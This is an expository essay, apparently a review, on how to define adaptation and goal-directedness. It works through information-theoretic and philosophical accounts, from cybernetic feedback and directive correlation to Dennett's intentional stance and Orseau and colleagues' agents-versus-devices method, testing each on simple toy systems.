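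Because Biehl fixes the present state, what a system perceives can change with that state. A switched-off thermostat, for example, perceives nothing. What a system perceives also depends on how far ahead we look. Clean water and water containing a slow poison may affect an animal in the same way for the next minute but not for the next day. Looking further ahead can therefore split one perception into several, but it never merges two.

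For perceptions, as for actions, Biehl has to consider alternatives to the entities in his toy universes. He compares an entity with others that share its past and then diverge from it. For one such pair in his noisy two-bit chain, which continuation occurs depends almost entirely on the cell outside the entity. When that cell is 0, the first continuation has a probability of about 0.99 and the second about 0.01, and when it is 1, these probabilities are reversed. A different comparison entity gives slightly different figures, because entities in this chain can overlap. In the chain without noise, each bit's present value determines its future, so the bits perceive nothing, although they do act.

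### Dependence and adaptation

An inverter always outputs the opposite of its input. Like the copier, it has one bit of mutual information between input and output. If a device succeeds when its output matches its input, the copier always succeeds and the inverter always fails. If success means a mismatch, the results are reversed. The coin and the clock succeed half the time by either standard, as does any device that ignores its input.

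Mutual information can't distinguish the copier from the inverter, because it doesn't depend on what the values stand for. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 on the outputs turns one device into the other. Adaptation is therefore a relation between what a system perceives, what it does, and a standard of success.

We can measure adaptation by comparing a device's success rate with the best rate it could achieve without its input. If the goal is to match the input, the copier gains 1/2, the inverter loses 1/2, and a copier that gets one bit in ten wrong gains 0.4. If the goal is to output 1, a device stuck at 1 always succeeds, and depending on the input could not improve on that. So perception can help with a goal only if the right action differs between situations.

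If we can choose the goal after seeing the behaviour, all dependence of outputs on inputs counts as adaptation. Any rule connecting the two is perfect for some goal, if only "do exactly what this device does". An account of adaptation therefore has to explain where the goal comes from, or at least restrict which goals are allowed.

### Why one step is not enough

The link between input and output is harder to see in the switch, because its setting is hidden.

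Suppose we watch a switch for one step, and its two settings are equally likely. It receives 0 and outputs 1. A switch set to "opposite" would do this, but so would a coin half the time. The input alone does not help predict the switch's output, so the mutual information between one input and one output is zero, as it is for the coin.

A longer sequence reveals the difference. The table gives the values, in bits, for *T* steps.

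| System | Uncertainty about the outputs | Uncertainty given the inputs | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | *T* | *T* | 0 |
| Clock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copier or inverter | *T* | 0 | *T* |
| Switch | *T* | 1 | *T* − 1 |

Anyone who knows the inputs can work out the switch's setting from its first output and then predict every later output. So, given the inputs, the switch's whole sequence has only one bit of uncertainty, while the coin's has *T* bits. A coin's outputs could match a switch's by chance, but over six steps only 2 of the coin's 64 equally likely rows fit a fixed setting. Low uncertainty alone doesn't show a link, because the clock also has just one bit. The switch differs from the clock in its mutual information, which grows with every step.

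This helps explain Biehl's remark that goal-directedness must "weave" an entity's actions and perceptions together so that they make sense as a sequence. It is also one of his reasons for wanting a definition of entities. Without one, we could not tell which actions and perceptions belong to the same system over time, so we could not assemble the sequence that might show a goal.

A sequence needs more than regularity to make sense. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, observes that purposeful behaviour typically has a structure in which some events would count as disruptions and others as proper parts. In one of her examples, a hungry cat stalks a pigeon, notices a large dog nearby, and retreats to lie in the sun and watch. The retreat would be puzzling by itself, but it makes sense given the stalking and the dog.

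The learner's change from copying to reversing is a much simpler case. It could look like a fault to someone who saw only the inputs and outputs, but the record of rewards explains it. (Whether a system would change its whole policy if its actions had different consequences is the question that the Discovering Agents method asks.)

A long sequence can show that a system's actions depend on its perceptions, but not that the dependence is useful. A switch set to "opposite" has *T* − 1 bits of mutual information even if the goal is to match, in which case the switch fails at every step.

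### Negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) was an early attempt to say when behaviour serves a goal. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces it to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that homes in on its target behaves purposefully in this sense. A clock does not, because its movement has no such final condition, even though the clock has a purpose for its maker. Because "can interpret" is vague, they also give a narrower notion, negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the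 object does.

A thermostat is the most familiar feedback device. It compares the room's temperature with a set point and turns the heater on when the room is too cold. The mathematics is simplest for a system that can both heat and cool, in proportion to the error. If *x* is the temperature and *x*\* the set point, and we ignore heat lost through the walls, then

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ + *k*(*x*\* − *x*ₙ),

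where *k* is the strength of the response. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 8 degrees shrinks to 4, 2 and then 1. If someone wires the system the wrong way round, so that *k* = −0.5, the error grows to 12, 18 and then 27. The response depends equally strongly on the temperature in both cases, but only the first brings the room closer to the set point. The two systems differ in the same way as the copier and the inverter.

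Feedback with the right sign can also fail by overcorrecting. With *k* = 2.5, an error of 8 degrees becomes −12, then 18, then −27. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this failure to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

However, adaptation can't consist only of feedback. A frog strikes at a fly too quickly for any signal to correct the movement once it has begun. Rosenblueth and colleagues still count the strike as purposeful, and require only that signals from the goal direct the behaviour at some time. Similarly, the copier can respond correctly to every input even though its outputs don't affect later inputs.

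Feedback also seems to occur where there is no goal. A ball in a bowl is clearly a mere process, like a falling stone, but if we push it up the side, it rolls back, overshoots, and comes to rest at the bottom after smaller and smaller swings. The further it is from the bottom, the more strongly gravity pulls it back, much as the heating system responds more strongly to a larger error.

Rosenblueth and colleagues can reply that only active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy, can be purposeful, and the ball's energy comes from the push. But they also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, and a soaring bird can surely be heading somewhere. Barandiaran and colleagues rejected energy use as a mark of agency because of a very similar case, the gliding bird.

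A different objection concerns goals that do not exist. Someone who searches the house for keys that are at the office is behaving purposefully, but there are no keys in the house to send signals, and the search can't succeed. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) replies that past experience guides us in such cases, not a future event. Similarly, the thermostat's set point is stored in the device, so it exists now even if the room never reaches that temperature.

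This answers the objection, but it makes the goal harder to find from the outside. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 30 degrees in a house that the heater can't warm beyond 22. The heater runs all the time, and the mutual information between the temperature and the heater's output is zero. We can't distinguish its behaviour from that of a heater with no thermostat. To find the set point, we would have to open the device or warm its sensor by hand. Rosenblueth and colleagues wanted to study objects through their inputs and outputs alone, so they would have to warm the sensor.

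### Directive correlation

Sommerhoff (1950), in *Analytical Biology*, proposed a definition of adaptation that does not require feedback. He looked at how an action fits the circumstances in which it occurs, and called the relation directive correlation. In simplified form, an action is directively correlated with a circumstance, with respect to a goal, if:

1. an earlier condition influences both the action and the circumstance, and could have been different;
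2. whichever of its possible values the earlier condition had taken, the resulting action and circumstance would together have led to the goal;
3. an action that results from one of these values would not have led to the goal in a circumstance that results from another.

When a gunner shoots down an aircraft, the aircraft's earlier course influences both where the gunner aims and where the aircraft is when the shell arrives. If the aircraft had been flying further left, the gunner would have aimed further left and still hit it. A gun fixed in one direction may also hit a passing aircraft, but only by luck, because its aim would have been the same whatever the aircraft's course.

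The test systems give equally clear results if we let the input bit persist until the output appears. If the goal is for the output to match the input, the copier meets the conditions, because for either input its output fits that input and would not have fitted the other. The inverter meets them only if the goal is a mismatch. The coin and the clock never meet them, because a different input would not have changed their outputs. The frog's strike can also qualify, since a fly further to the left would have led to a strike further to the left.

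Directive correlation offers another way to deal with the missing keys. Although the search fails, it would have succeeded if the keys had been in a drawer or a coat pocket. To use this reply, we have to relax the second condition, because the actual search does not reach its goal. The reply also works only for achievable goals. An alchemist looking for a stone that turns lead into gold would fail in any circumstances, so we would need to refer to the alchemist's beliefs.

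Sommerhoff requires the action and the circumstance to be independent variables, in the sense that the laws of nature would allow any combination of them. Without this requirement, the ball in the bowl would again seem to qualify, because the push influences both the ball's distance from the bottom and the force that pulls it back, and the force always suits the distance. But the distance fixes the force, so the force is not a separate response. A gun's aim does meet the requirement, because nothing in mechanics prevents the gun from pointing the wrong way.

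This is a better reply than the one about energy, but it depends on what we hold fixed. If we turned the bowl upside down, the ball would roll away from the centre, just as a wrongly wired heating system drives the temperature away from the set point. The ball fails Sommerhoff's test because we take the shape of the bowl as given, and the heating system passes because we allow that its wiring could have been different. The copier would also fail if we treated copying as one of its fixed laws. We had to make the same choice to say that the switch acts and the copier does not.

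### How much sensing can improve control

Another way to separate the ball from the thermostat is to ask how much perception contributes to the result. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, answer this in bits. In their model, a controller tries to reduce the uncertainty about the state of some other system, *X*. An open-loop controller acts without any information about that state, like a hand brake. A closed-loop controller first takes a reading, so its own state, *C*, carries information about *X*. They prove that

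Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*; *C*),

where Δ*H* is the number of bits of uncertainty that the controller removes, and Δ*H*(open) is the most that it could remove without sensing. Each bit of information that the controller gathers can therefore improve on blind control by at most one bit.

In their simplest example, a system has one bit, *x*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a controller can either leave it alone or flip it. Without a reading of *x*, neither action helps, because flipping a random bit leaves it just as random. With a perfect reading, the controller can leave every 0 alone and flip every 1. The final state is then always 0, so one bit of information has removed one bit of uncertainty.

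Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, add a sensor that gives the wrong reading with probability *e*. A wrong reading makes the controller flip a 0 or leave a 1 alone, so the final state is 1 exactly when the reading is wrong.

| Chance of a wrong reading | Information gathered (bits) | Uncertainty removed (bits) | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|
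| 0 | 1 | 1 | Always 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 nine times in ten |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 at random |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Always 1 |

In every row, the controller removes as much uncertainty as the bound allows. It can remove less when one starting value is more likely than the other. If *x* is 1 one time in five and the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the controller gathers about 0.36 bits of information but removes only about 0.25 bits of uncertainty.

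The measure leaves out whether the controller puts the system in the right state, as the last row of the table shows. The sensor there is always wrong but carries as much information as a perfect one, and the controller removes all the uncertainty while putting the system in the wrong state every time. As with the copier and the inverter, we need a goal to tell which controller has succeeded. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control requires more than limiting entropy, though they regard the ability to limit it as a prerequisite.

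The bound gives a good answer to the ball in the bowl. Touchette and Lloyd note that if an action takes both 0 and 1 to 0, the controller needs no information to use it. A bowl likewise brings the ball to the bottom wherever it starts. This greatly reduces the uncertainty about the ball's position, but blind control accounts for all of the reduction, so none of it is due to perception. By contrast, a thermostat can do better than a heater on a fixed schedule because it responds to unexpected weather.

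Some systems can't be controlled blindly at all. One example in both papers is the logistic map, a simple equation whose solutions can be chaotic:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *r* *x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ).

In the chaotic range, small differences in *x* grow on average from one step to the next, so any uncertainty about the starting point grows too. If that uncertainty doubles at every step, a controller must gather at least one bit of information per step to stop it growing. In a simulation with *r* = 3.7825, Touchette and Lloyd switched on a feedback controller at step 50. It made small changes to *r* in proportion to the error and kept *x* close to 0.7355, a value at which *x* would stay if nothing disturbed it. When they switched the controller off at step 150, the instability returned immediately.

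The bound is much less informative about sequences than about single steps. The many-step version compares the total improvement with the sum of the information that the controller has about the system's state at each step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) describes this version as very weak, because the sum leaves out the connections between earlier readings and the present action. The improvement may exceed the sum under some strategies, and the result guarantees only that there is a strategy for which it does not. This is a serious limitation for a theory of adaptation, since a system with memory can act on something it perceived long before.

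### Scrambling a system's information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, build a goal into their measure of information. They distinguish syntactic information, which is any correlation between a system and its environment, from semantic information, which is the part that helps the system keep existing. To tell them apart, they ask what would happen to the system if we destroyed the correlation and left everything else unchanged.

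In one of their examples, birds have hidden food in a forest and remember where it is. If we move each bird to a randomly chosen environment, the birds still have their memories and each environment still has its food, but the memories no longer match where the food is. More of the birds will die within a year, so their information was valuable to them. If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to crumble within a year. Hurricanes need a constant supply of energy, unlike rocks, but they also do no worse over the next hour if we move them to other places with warm ocean and cool air. Rocks and hurricanes therefore get very little value from information about their surroundings.

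Formally, the test replaces the joint probabilities of system and environment at the start, *p*(*x*, *y*), with the product *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*), which removes all mutual information between them. We then let both versions run for a chosen time and compare the system's viability, *V*, which measures the degree to which it still exists:

value of information = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled).

Suppose that food is in one of two places with equal probability, that an animal survives only if it goes to the right one, and that *V* is the probability of survival. An animal that knows the place and goes there always survives. After scrambling, it survives half the time, so its information has a value of 1/2. If an animal knows the place but always goes to the other one, its information has a value of −1/2, because scrambling would save it half the time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a mutant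 bacterium that senses the direction of food and swims away from it. The copier and the inverter have the same two values when the goal is matching, so the test distinguishes adaptation from mere dependence.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert can also measure how much of a system's information is useful. They look for the scrambling that destroys as much information as possible without reducing viability, and count what remains as semantic. If the animal had 1,000 further bits of information about its surroundings that made no difference to its survival, scrambling only those would leave its viability unchanged, so just one of the 1,001 bits would count as semantic.

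This version tests information that the system has at the start, such as the birds' memories. A second version, for systems such as a bacterium that keeps measuring its surroundings, scrambles the environment's continuing influence. It relies on transfer entropy, which is how many bits the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the system's next state once the system's present state is known. This is close to a measure of perception in Biehl's sense. It is one bit for the switch, whose setting we know in this case, and zero for the coin and the clock. The second version thus tests whether perceptions help to keep the system in existence.

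Kolchinsky and Wolpert usually measure viability by negative entropy, −*H*(*X*), where *X* is the system's state at the end of the chosen time. By one estimate, only about one in 2 to the power of 46 million arrangements of a bacterium's atoms makes a living bacterium, so a system whose state is very uncertain is almost certainly not alive. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert concede that low entropy does not guarantee survival. Bacteria that always froze into the same lifeless state would also have low entropy, just as the controller with the always-wrong sensor reliably produced the wrong result. Measuring viability by the probability of being in a viable state would avoid this problem, but we would have to specify which states are viable, which is extremely hard for a bacterium.

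A more basic objection is that the scientist still chooses the goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise other theories for relying on goals that an outsider assigns, yet they admit that their own viability function also comes from outside the system. The goal could instead come from natural selection. On that view, a small black spot in a frog's field of vision means a fly because responding to such spots helped the frog's ancestors eat. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject this approach because it depends on a system's history and does not apply to things that never underwent selection, such as non-living systems.

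They defend viability mainly by arguing that it applies to any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, and that almost any other goal requires the system to continue to exist. They also suggest that one might eventually derive the viability function from the dynamics of the system and its environment, for example from the states the two tend to move towards.

The defence is reasonable for organisms but less so for other goal-directed systems. The homing torpedo is one of Rosenblueth and colleagues' clearest examples of purpose, and it destroys itself when it hits its target. If we scrambled its information about the target, it would be more likely to miss and survive, so the test would give that information a negative value, as it does for the bacterium that swims away from food. The test would give a thermostat's information no value, as with the rock, because a thermostat lasts just as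 long on the wall of the wrong room. (Whether thermostats are agents is a further question.) The information would have positive value for both devices if we replaced survival with hitting the target or keeping the room at the set temperature, but then we would have to supply the goal ourselves.

Baltieri (2023), in *First-principles definitions of agents*, counts this openness to other goals as a strength of the framework. The paper also lists two limitations, that the framework does not settle on a specific goal and that it assumes we already know which system is the agent. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest dealing with the second limitation by choosing the boundary, timescale and starting probabilities that give the most semantic information. This search could pick out a bird or a bacterium without our specifying it first. But it would still need a viability function, and if that function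 measured survival, the search would miss the torpedo.

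## The intentional stance: does attributing goals predict better?

We can ask whether attributing goals to a system helps us predict what it will do without settling where those goals come from. This is the idea behind the intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The philosopher Dennett (1971) explained it in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a chess computer, whose moves an opponent can try to predict in three ways.

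From the physical stance, the opponent would work out the next move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. We use the physical stance for simple things and for breakdowns, as when we predict that an unplugged computer won't respond. From the design stance, we ignore what the machine is made of and assume that it will work as designed. Someone who knows the program can predict the next move by following its instructions.

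By 1971, the best chess programs had become too complex even for their own designers to predict in this way. An opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance, assuming that the program would choose the best move and working out which move that was. The assumption makes prediction much easier but riskier. A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine breaks down, and one from the intentional stance also fails if the program plays badly.

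### From perceptions to predictions

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains how to predict a thing's behavior from the intentional stance. We first decide to treat it as a rational agent. We then work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and which desires it ought to have. Finally, we predict that it will act to further its desires in light of its beliefs.

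What a system has perceived helps determine which beliefs we attribute to it. Dennett's rule is to credit a system with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. If someone was awake and watching while a gun was loaded, we assume they know it is loaded. We don't assume that people in a room know the ratio of spectacle wearers to trouser wearers, although they could easily count, because they have no interest in it. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the believer had good reason to trust. For desires, we start with survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add whatever the system believes is a means to them. We also start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our estimate when predictions fail.

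Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at the hole on its left and cheese at the hole on its right. We predict that it will go right, without knowing anything about its muscles or training. If the cat and the cheese changed places, we would predict that it would go left. The mouse still wants cheese and wants to avoid cats, but it acts differently because it sees something different. Biehl expects goals to connect perceptions and actions in this way.

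Dennett defended such predictions against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs or desires. Suppose a mouse has learned to take exactly four steps forward and press a bar with its nose to get food. If a law connected the stimulus with these movements, and we moved the bar an inch further away, the mouse would take four steps and jab its nose into the air. We expect it to take a fifth step, because its movements depend on its goal. Skinner's followers might answer that the law connects the stimulus with a result, the bar going down, rather than with particular movements. Dennett replies with the example of a man who has learned to press the button under the longer of two pictures. If we show him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is, we expect him to choose the line that *looks* longer,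 because his choice depends on how things appear to him. Dennett had run neither experiment, but few people would doubt his predictions.

One worry about this method is circularity, because we attribute beliefs and desires together. A man standing under a tree may believe that it is raining, but we can infer this only if we assume that he wants to stay dry. If a prediction fails, we can change the belief or the desire until they fit his behaviour. Dennett accepts this circularity and relies on three things to limit it: a creature's evident needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. An organism's goal therefore has much the same source as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure, which scores information by how much it helps a system to keep existing, while a chess computer's goal comes from the rules of chess.

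### The lectern and the Martian

The intentional stance works on a surprising range of things. Dennett applies it to mammals, birds, clams, thermostats and apple trees. In these terms, a gardener in a place with late spring storms should choose apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has arrived. The stance even works for lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground, and that you can protect a water pump by giving the lightning a better path.

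This raises the question of whether the strategy excludes anything. Dennett imagines someone who claims that a lectern is a fully rational agent, which believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. An agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

He replies that the attribution gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose a belief and a desire to fit. In a later reply to the philosopher Mark Richard, *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) adds that no single successful prediction counts for much. What matters is that behaviour is "voluminously" predictable. If we assume that people are rational, we can make any number of new predictions about them, and most come true. We have only one prediction about the lectern, which we can only repeat, and if someone carried it out of the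 room, we would have to invent a new desire.

This reply leads to a harder objection, that we may need the intentional stance only because we know too little. Engineers who understand a thermostat completely have no need to treat it as an agent. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. They can predict everything that happens on Wall Street from the movements of particles, without attributing beliefs to anyone. If only limited observers need to attribute beliefs to us, whether we have beliefs seems to depend on who is observing us.

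In 1971, Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it, which seems to concede the point. Ten years later, he rejected that reading. He argued that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact.

He also argued that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as the broker ordered 500 shares in General Motors. But countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and the Martians might not see what these movements have in common.

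Dennett describes a contest in which a human and a Martian overhear one side of a telephone call. A woman learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to buy some wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating the whole journey, including how the car slows down at a junction and so avoids a crash. The human's ability to predict the result from a few words looks like magic to the Martian.

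The example shows that physics alone leaves a regularity unexplained. It can't show that physics predicts less, because the Martian doesn't lose the prediction contest. Dennett later granted that some unimaginably long list of physical conditions would match any prediction from the intentional stance. But we don't conclude that herbivores are unreal just because a similar list would match "is a herbivore".

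This is a good answer to the claim that beliefs and goals are illusions, but it is less helpful for separating agents from mere processes, because it also works for things without goals. Dennett compares the many ways of ordering shares with the many ways of making a spark plug. Clocks also come in many forms, and a Martian who saw only particles would miss what they have in common. Yet the design stance is enough to predict what a clock will do. Dennett points out that almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery.

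Dennett thinks a thermostat and a person differ only in degree, though the degree is enormous. We could attach a thermostat's control mechanism to different sensors and outputs and make it regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its "beliefs" are about temperature. As we give it eyes, a knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it can do fewer and fewer other jobs without being reorganised. Once we can't think of another environment in which it would work, Dennett is willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

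On Bennett's account in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, a goal is instead worth attributing when different perceptions lead to different actions that all serve the same end. An animal may seek food in many ways, each triggered by different sensory inputs. A physiological account is unlikely to find anything that all these behaviours share and other behaviours lack, so only the goal shows what unites them. A thermostat responds to one kind of input in one way, and its mechanism already explains why its responses are alike.

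### Patterns in the noise

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) draws its account of what makes a pattern real from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. Data contain a pattern if we can describe them in fewer bits than it takes to list them item by item. A shorter description can exist even if no one has found it.

Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows black bars. A list of the dots takes 900 bits, but "ten black, ten white, repeat" takes far fewer. If noise has changed some dots, we also have to list the exceptions. By the entropy formula, this takes about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong and about 730 if one in four is. If half are wrong, listing the exceptions takes 900 bits, as many as listing every dot, so there is no pattern left.

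He then returns to the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Biehl also uses. A configuration of about ten trillion cells can work as a general-purpose computer that plays chess. The physical stance predicts it perfectly, because one simple rule determines every cell and nothing is hidden. But this requires calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, while someone who recognises the chess program can often work out the next move in their head. Their prediction will occasionally be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may drift in and wreck it.

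Dennett accepts that two different patterns can be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones predict Ella's behaviour by attributing somewhat different beliefs and desires to her. Both do much better than chance, but they sometimes disagree, even about momentous choices, and each is sometimes right. Dennett holds that there may be no further fact about which beliefs and desires are really hers. If he is right, attributing goals to a system can clearly help to predict it even when it is unclear which goals the system has.

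The intentional stance gives the result Biehl wanted for noise. No set of beliefs and desires lets us predict a fair coin more than half the time, so the coin is not an intentional system, although it acts. The clock is not one either, because we can predict it perfectly without attributing goals to it. The learner, like the thermostat, is harder to classify. If we say that it wants to be rewarded, we can predict that it will settle on the rewarded rule, but we can also predict this from a one-sentence description of its mechanism.

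### Apparent actions and apparent goals

Intuition is enough to judge whether attributing goals helps predict a lectern or a stockbroker, but harder cases need a measure. Biehl and Polani (2015), in *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, proposed two measures for a passive observer with a memory who watches a sequence of sensor values. They asked only what would look like agency to this observer and deliberately ignored what causes the sequence.

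An apparent action occurs when the observer sees the same thing twice, with the same memory state both times, but something different follows. Since neither the observation nor the memory explains the difference, the observer suspects a hidden mechanism. The amount of apparent action in the sequence is the conditional entropy

*H*(*S*′ | *S*, *M*),

where *S* is the present observation, *M* the observer's memory state, and *S*′ the next observation. The observer estimates the probabilities from how often things happen in the sequence. Unlike Biehl's later definition of action, this one needs only a single history and depends on the observer, so lightning would again be an action for the Romans and not for us.

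Biehl and Polani define apparent goal-directedness as compressibility. They reason that pursuing a goal leaves a pattern in the recorded sequence, and that any pattern makes the sequence compressible. Their measure is the sequence's length in bits minus its length after compression with a program such as gzip. They require both apparent action and apparent goal-directedness, and apply these criteria to three examples.

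| Example | Apparent actions | Apparent goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| Brownian particle, jostled at random by molecules | Yes | Very low |
| Ball thrown through the air | None, if the observer remembers the previous observation | High |
| Thief guessing the combination of a safe | Yes | Some |

The particle fails because its movements have almost no pattern. The ball's path is easy to compress, because the equations of motion describe all of it. Whether the ball seems to act depends on the observer's memory. A ball thrown straight up passes each height twice, once rising and once falling. An observer with no memory sees it go higher from a given height the first time and lower the second, and suspects a hidden mechanism. An observer who remembers the previous position can work out the ball's speed and direction, so the ball no longer seems to act.

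The thief returns to the same starting position before each attempt but then tries a different combination, which counts as an apparent action. The attempts also follow a pattern, since the thief never tries a combination twice, but it is fairly weak. If the thief tries all 1,000 combinations of a three-digit lock in random order, a list of the attempts takes about 10,000 bits, and knowing that none is repeated saves about 1,400 of them. A program like gzip, which compresses data by finding repetition, would probably not detect this pattern.

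The measures give a strange result for a more methodical thief who tries the combinations in numerical order. An observer who remembers the last attempt can predict the next one, so this thief performs no apparent actions and fails the test, as the ball does. Biehl and Polani acknowledge that an adversary can fool the observer by being predictable, or by relying on luck, because completely random behaviour can't be compressed.

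A more serious problem is that compressibility detects any pattern, whether or not it relates to a goal. For example, a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty per toss, so it performs apparent actions. An ideal compression program could save the other 0.53 bits per toss, so the coin is also apparently goal-directed. Relative to the length of the record, it is much more so than the thief, even though it perceives no more than a fair coin does.

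The observer also watches a single sequence, which isn't divided into what the system perceives and what it does. If we record the copier's random input and its output together, the next pair is unpredictable, which counts as an apparent action, although the unpredictability comes entirely from the input. Each pair takes two bits to record but compresses to one, because the output repeats the input. The copier therefore passes both tests. The inverter gets the same scores, regardless of which device does what its owner wants.

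### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) separate inputs from outputs in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a system as a device by specifying directly how its outputs depend on its inputs, and as an agent by specifying a goal from which the outputs follow. Every physical system can be described both ways, so they ask which description explains its behaviour better.

Some of Dennett's examples compare describing a system as an agent with describing it as a device. Newton's laws predict a falling stone's path directly. If we said instead that the stone wants to reach the ground, we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. Part of the Go program AlphaGo is a network that simply turns board positions into moves. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while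 "it wants to win at Go" is very short. So a system can be purely reactive and still be easier to describe as an agent.

To compare the descriptions, Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after we have seen the evidence. They consider a whole set of possible devices and a whole set of possible goal-seekers. Each member of a set gives a probability to the outputs that the system actually produced, given its inputs. *D* is the average of these probabilities over all the devices, weighted by how plausible each device was beforehand, and *G* is the same average over the goal-seekers. If "agent" and "device" each start with a probability of 1/2, then

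*P*(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

*G* and *D* measure how well each set predicts, because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given what came before.

They tested the method in a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. An object moves up, down, left or right along a path the experimenters choose. A device reacts only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. With six kinds of cell and four moves, there are 24 situations, and about 10¹⁴ ways of assigning one move to each. In practice, the method learns the probabilities as it goes. If the object has been in a situation *N* times and made a certain move *n* of those times, the probability of that move the next time is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 4). A move's probability therefore starts at 1/4 and rises to 2/5 if the object makes that move the first time, then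 to 3/6 if it does so again the second time.

Four goal-seekers, one for each balloon, start with equal weights. Each calculates the shortest route to its balloon, takes a best move with probability 1 − *ε*, and otherwise makes a mistake. All values of the error rate *ε* from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. If each of 20 steps has only one best move toward a balloon and the object always takes it, that balloon's goal-seeker gives the path a probability of 1/21. Random moves would produce the same path about once in a trillion attempts.

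The table shows the results as negative natural logarithms of *D* and *G*, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Behaviour | Devices | Goal-seekers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
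| Heads for one balloon, then changes to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

Most of these results match intuition. An object that goes straight to a balloon is about 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device. The slow route to the blue balloon also counts as goal-directed, because the balloon is so hard to reach that even a slow route is good evidence of a goal.

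To account for the change of balloons, Orseau and colleagues added the assumption that goals can change, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*. A goal-seeker that always wanted the same balloon would have made many mistakes on this path, and its score is 92.1, much worse than the devices' 64.5. Each change of goal lowers the probability of the path, so an agent can change its goal occasionally but not constantly.

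The goal-seekers have an advantage in this comparison because they choose their moves based on the object's position on the map, while the devices use only the cell in front and the last move. A device with a separate rule for every position could also describe the straight path, but it would need many more rules. The goal-seekers' success is therefore due partly to goals and partly to the extra information.

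The two clearest devices had a different disadvantage. The object that turns at walls could be described as wanting to avoid them, but avoiding walls wasn't among the four goals, so the experiment never compared that description with the reactive rule. Orseau and colleagues consider the description unnecessary because the rule is simple enough. Adding goals without limit wouldn't solve the problem, because every deterministic policy fits some goal and everything could then count as an agent. The comparison only works if contrived goals get very little weight.

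### Random behaviour and the choice of priors

The random path matters most for Biehl's proposal that a source of noise can never be an agent. The method gives it a probability of 0.08 of being an agent, which may look like a moderately confident verdict that it is a device. But someone who gave each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 at every step would score 138.6, which is better than either set. Neither kind of description explains the random path, and the method calls it a device only because it has to choose between them. If we added "pure noise" as a third hypothesis with the same starting probability, noise would get about 95%, "device" about 5%, and "agent" less than 1%. (A maximum-entropy measure of goal-directedness avoids this difficulty by using random behaviour as its zero point.)

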